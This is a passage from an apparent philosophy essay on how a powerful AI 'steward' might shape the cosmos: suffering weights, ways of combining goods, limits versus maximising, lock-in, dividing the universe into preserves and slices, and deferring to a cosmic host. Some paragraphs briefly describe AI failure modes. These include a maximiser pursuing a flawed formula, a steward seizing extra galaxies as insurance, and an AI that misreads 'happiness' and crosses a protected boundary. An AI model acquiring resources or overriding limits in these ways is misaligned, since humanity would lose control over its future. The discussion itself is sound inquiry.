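| 10 times as bad | 9% |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.1% |
| So bad that no amount of happiness makes up for it | any share above zero |

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates the extra weight of suffering at about 4 to 10 times, after allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. With that weight, one miserable mind in a billion hardly affects the total.

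In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding defends the view in the last row. He argues that people in the worst agony judge it unbearable and beyond compensation, and that sympathising with them means taking this judgement seriously. Pearce expressed the same intuition when he wrote that no amount of happiness for some could justify Auschwitz.

But people make extreme judgements in ecstasy too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both of exaggerating, but if judgements made in agony count, it is hard to see why these shouldn't. Someone on Vinding's side can answer that a mind in agony needs help, whereas nobody misses out on ecstasy if a mind is never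 created. This is a good reason to relieve agony before creating new joy, but it doesn't show that joy could never make up for agony.

Some people hold a more radical view, with roots in Epicurus and Buddhism, that happiness just is the absence of suffering. Sotala and Gloor explain that, on this view, pleasure is useful because it takes our attention away from thirst, boredom and worry. A concert would then be good for people who are restless without it, but creating a new mind so that it can enjoy music would achieve nothing. Anyone who accepts this view has to reject the proposal's first premise as it applies to experiences of beauty.

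The strict view about agony has trouble with borderline cases and small risks. Suppose that enough beauty can compensate for a pain of intensity 99 but not for one of intensity 100. One second at 100 would then be worse than a trillion years at 99. And if every project carries a tiny risk of causing agony, a steward that followed the strict view would leave the cosmos empty.

A ceiling on value can also make a future very sensitive to misery, even if suffering has no special weight. Suppose that all the goods in the future can contribute at most 1, and that one happy solar system already contributes 0.5. If bad things follow the same curve, one miserable solar system contributes −0.5. A civilisation that settled all 10²² stars within its reach and made every solar system happy except for one miserable one would score at most 0.5, no better than a single happy solar system alone.

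Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this result, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find that it leads to another just as strange. If happiness and misery exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, the whole would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system would turn it into a mostly great future.

A steward that designs minds could avoid much of this dispute by leaving out the capacity for agony, as Pearce proposed. Both sides could then accept the same cosmos, though they would still disagree about accidents, about wild animals on planets that the steward preserves, and about whether to create anyone for the sake of tragic beauty. On that last question, Marilyn Adams's requirement that a life be good for the person who lives it would rule out the worst cases.

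### Five goods, added or multiplied

A cosmos without misery could still lack freedom or friendship. How much this matters depends on how goods combine. Suppose there are five goods, say beauty, happiness, freedom, knowledge and friendship, and each can range from absent to fully achieved.

| State of the five goods | Value if goods add up | Value if goods multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Four fully achieved, one absent | 80% | 0% |
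| All at 90 per cent | 90% | 59% |
| All at 60 per cent | 60% | 8% |
| Beauty fully achieved, the others at 10 per cent | 28% | 0.01% |

If goods add up, a steward that neglects friendship loses a fifth of the possible value. That might be a sensible sacrifice if beauty takes far fewer resources to produce, but the steward loses all the value if goods multiply. Multiplication also changes which improvements are worth making. When beauty is at 90 per cent and freedom at 10, ten more points of freedom double the total, while ten more points of beauty raise it by only 11 per cent.

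In the toy model from *No Easy Eutopia*, a future's score is the product of five random factors. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, about 7 per cent of the score at the 99.9th percentile.

As evidence for multiplication, Moorhouse and MacAskill point to people whose lives go well apart from severe depression or chronic pain. Their wellbeing may be closer to that of the median life than to that of the best lives. This is a good reason to doubt that goods simply add up, but it does not establish full multiplication, because the life of a loved and successful person with no relief from pain is still worth something. The multiplied total also depends on how one counts the goods. Splitting beauty into art and natural beauty, each at 60 per cent, lowers the total from 7.8 to 4.7 per cent although nothing in the world has changed.

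On MacAskill's scale, a score of 8 per cent means that a future with 60 per cent of every good is exactly as good as an 8 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. This is hard to believe, because most people would surely prefer to have 60 per cent of every good for certain. Someone who agrees can take the fifth root of the product, which gives this future a score of 60 per cent and still gives zero to a future that lacks one good entirely. One can therefore believe that neglecting a good is disastrous without believing that moderate success is almost worthless.

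*Better Futures* gives other reasons to think that a near-best future, with at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible one, is a narrow target. The essays describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are happy and free, wars have ended and nature has recovered. Even this society could lose most of the possible value. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them votes and soon lose everything distinctively human. It might ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Avoiding one of these mistakes can mean making another, so often no choice is safe on every reasonable view.

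A society that drifts will probably miss a narrow target. But a maximiser would pursue whatever target its makers set, and MacAskill thinks we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best futures look like. He would aim first for what he calls *viatopia*, a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society can steer towards a near-best future as it learns what that would be.

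### Limits instead of a maximum

A steward could also give up maximising. The cybernetician Ross Ashby argued in 1972 that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. A gardener, for instance, keeps the soil neither too wet nor too dry and the plants neither crowded nor sparse. Maximising the water would flood the garden.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses Ashby's argument to oppose the idea of an AI with a single utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. Real-world variables affect one another, so the number of possible outcomes grows explosively. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. Nobody could write a formula that anticipates every side effect, just as King Midas failed to foresee the effects of wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold.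 Animals instead have many partly conflicting drives, such as hunger and fear, which keep one another from going to extremes.

A steward built on this principle would have a minimum for freedom, friendship and each of the other goods, and a maximum for suffering, and would make things beautiful within those limits. If it kept all five goods above 60 per cent, the multiplied total could still be as low as about 8 per cent, so coming close to the best future would require much higher minimums.

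The chess example is weaker than Heylighen suggests. Chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves, yet they beat every human player while maximising a single score. A maximiser can't be perfect when there are so many possibilities, but it could still be very powerful. A powerful maximiser with an imperfect formula is the danger in the story of Midas, so this objection supports Ashby's advice even though it undermines part of Heylighen's case.

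Limits aren't completely safe either. A steward that wanted to be as certain as possible of staying within them might take over extra galaxies as insurance, so its limits would have to cover its own power too.

### Who may choose for everyone

Someone has to set the limits, and people disagree about them. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is right, rather than about the facts. One common approach is to choose the option with the best average result across moral views, weighted by how likely each view is to be true. Suppose a steward gives the experience version of the proposal a 40 per cent chance of being right. A cosmos that scores 100 on that version and 0 on every other view has an expected score of 40, so a mixed cosmos that scores 70 on all of them is the better choice. A common scale is hard to find, though, because it isn't obvious how many units of pleasure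 a hedonist should exchange for a unit of somebody else's untouched nature.

A mistake matters most when nobody can correct it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists several events that could lead to lock-in, including the arrival of artificial general intelligence, the creation of a permanent world government, decisions about the rights of digital minds, and the allocation of resources in space. In one example, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable, because it would reduce diversity and tighten control over citizens. The expected value of the future would be 0.95 of what it could be with the government, compared with 0.99 without it. Similarly, a steward that kept everyone safe but imposed one style of beauty on them could do more harm than good.

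We can't rely on such a choice being corrected over time. An immortal dictator might refuse to learn what is good because they fear they would come to want it. Extremely rich people might spend most of their wealth on ideals once they had nothing left to buy for themselves, but *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that their ideal might be to build endless temples to a favourite god.

The suggested remedies include a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. A cosmic maximiser would lose little from such delays. The sphere of galaxies that we could ever affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by one light year each year in today's distances. The sphere therefore loses about one part in 5.5 billion of its volume each year, or fewer than four of its 20 billion galaxies. A million years of discussion would put about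 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, a far smaller loss than wasting one per cent of their value through a mistake about how to use them. This calculation leaves out the people who would suffer in the meantime and the danger that a less patient rival would settle the galaxies first.

A steward that was certain about beauty might still have no right to impose it. Much of taste is personal, and people who dislike the result gain nothing from others' delight in it. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, observe that a fair procedure should arguably take account of everyone the decision affects. Most of them do not exist yet, and the decision will determine which ever do, so at best somebody could speak on their behalf.

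Surveys can at least show what people want now. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, asked in an online survey what a future civilisation should strive for. More than 14,000 people answered, and the most popular goal was to minimise suffering, ahead of maximising positive experience. The respondents were volunteers, and many were probably already interested in AI, so they may not be typical.

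Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked people more directly about populations in nine experiments with 5,776 participants, published in 2022. Participants thought a population needs more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall. They also considered creating a new happy person good rather than neutral. These findings, together with the very low support for constant artificial pleasure in Kimberly Inglis's experiment, suggest that most people want neither an empty cosmos nor a uniformly blissful one. But none of the researchers asked participants how much freedom or comfort they would give up for beauty. People are also often insensitive to scale when they say what they would pay to help others, so they may answer questions about billions of galaxies as if they were about one planet.

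### Preserves and slices

People who can't agree on one future might divide the universe. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) quotes such a proposal from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the best use of human bodies might be to turn them into hedonium, which would greatly increase total pleasure but be very bad for humanity. Bostrom suggested keeping a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years, and converting everything else.

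This would take about one galaxy in 20 billion from the hedonists. It would also satisfy people who want a good future of a familiar size, and it meets the objection that nobody should have to die to make room for better minds. But anyone who thinks the value of human civilisation grows in proportion to its size would see a very large loss, because humanity gives up all the galaxies that the hedonists gain. If hedonism is false, nearly the whole universe may go to waste. A supporter of beauty could fill those galaxies with varied minds and works of art, which would answer the complaint about monoculture. That would not satisfy Holmes Rolston, who wanted people to respect what nature had made there.

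Baum and Owe generalise the idea in their Earth-Cosmos Binary, in which people preserve Earth and some region around it for existing life, and rearrange the rest of the accessible cosmos to be as valuable as possible. They leave open where the boundary runs, how people live inside it and what counts as valuable. They argue that the plan could prevent a war between those who want to transform the cosmos and those who fear being replaced. The plan is also a hedge, because there would still be life on Earth if an AI that was supposed to maximise happiness filled the rest of space with smiley faces instead.

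That protection depends on the AI respecting the boundary, and an AI that has misunderstood "happiness" might misunderstand "Earth" too. Baum and Owe acknowledge that a failing AI could cross the boundary. They also admit that they can't definitively answer someone who would replace humans with superior minds everywhere, since they agree that it is wrong to favour a species merely for being that species. They are more confident in rejecting Rolston's position. They find it almost unthinkable to turn Earth into a dead planet and clearly good to turn dead planets into Earths. But a preservationist can agree that Earth is better than Mars and still object to transforming every dead planet.

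In one variant, each moral faction gets its own wedge of the cosmos, extending outwards from Earth. In another, the settlers leave preserves around any inhabited planets they find. Giving each faction a wedge addresses the complaint about imposed taste much better than a single standard does. If three factions were equally likely to win a contest for the whole cosmos, a faction that values galaxies linearly would value a guaranteed third as much as a one in three chance of getting everything. A faction that values each extra galaxy less than the last would prefer the guaranteed third. Dividing the cosmos would also let the factions avoid the contest.

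Dividing the cosmos into slices works less well for suffering. A lover of Gothic cathedrals loses little if the neighbouring slice is full of glass towers, but someone who thinks that nothing can make up for torture will object to it in any slice. A ban on extreme suffering would therefore have to apply in all of them. Division can also fail if a society's value is the product of its goods, so that lacking one makes it worthless. Five slices that each perfected one good and ignored the other four would then be worth nothing, so each faction would have to include goods that it did not put first.

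Even with separate slices, the factions might all choose much the same way of life, unless they treated variety as a public good, as MacAskill's newsletter describes it. Suppose each of ten groups can live in the way it likes best, which is worth 100 to that group, or in a distinctive way, which is worth 99. Each group also gains 0.2 for every group that lives distinctively, including itself. A group that changes alone gets 99.2 instead of 100, so no group will change alone. If all ten change, each gets 101. They would therefore all benefit from a treaty to live distinctively, or from a common fund that pays groups to do so.

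This produces variety without anyone imposing it or being made worse off. But the expansion of space will eventually separate the groups, and after that nobody could check whether the others were keeping the agreement. To make the agreement last, the founders might have to build a love of their distinctive way of life into their descendants, which would be another form of lock-in.

### Deferring to the neighbours

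Most of these plans treat the universe as ours to divide, but it may not be if Bostrom is right that there is a cosmic host of far more powerful beings. His *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* gives several ways this could be true. For example, the universe may be infinite, we may be living in a simulation, or there may be a god.

If such beings have norms and can affect us, it is prudent to follow them. Bostrom thinks it may also be morally right. A traveller sharing a sleeping compartment may have to leave the window open if everyone else has asked her to, even if she is strong enough to close it. And if there are moral facts, beings who know far more than we do about everything else have probably discovered more of them too.

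The norms might allow each civilisation some resources for projects of its own, so humanity could still have a region to fill with beauty. But Bostrom doesn't think we should decide by ourselves how large that region is. Influence over the cosmos might be divided by person, by civilisation or by unit of energy, and we should not insist on whichever rule seems fairest to us. He adds that arriving with "a hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong.

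Deferring to the host is a better response to the charge of arrogance than any of the divisions. Its main weakness is that the host hasn't told us its norms, and people who guess at them will be tempted to assume it shares their tastes. Bostrom suggests that we could hold resources in reserve until we know more, though he points out that the norms might also apply to what we do now.

The host might also be cruel. Stapledon's Star Maker would count as a host, and its liking for tragic universes would give us a reason to fear it but hardly a moral reason to help it. A steward willing to defer about art, territory and energy use could still refuse to create minds in agony for a neighbour's sake. It would then be insisting on one of its own norms, possibly at great risk to everyone it was meant to protect.
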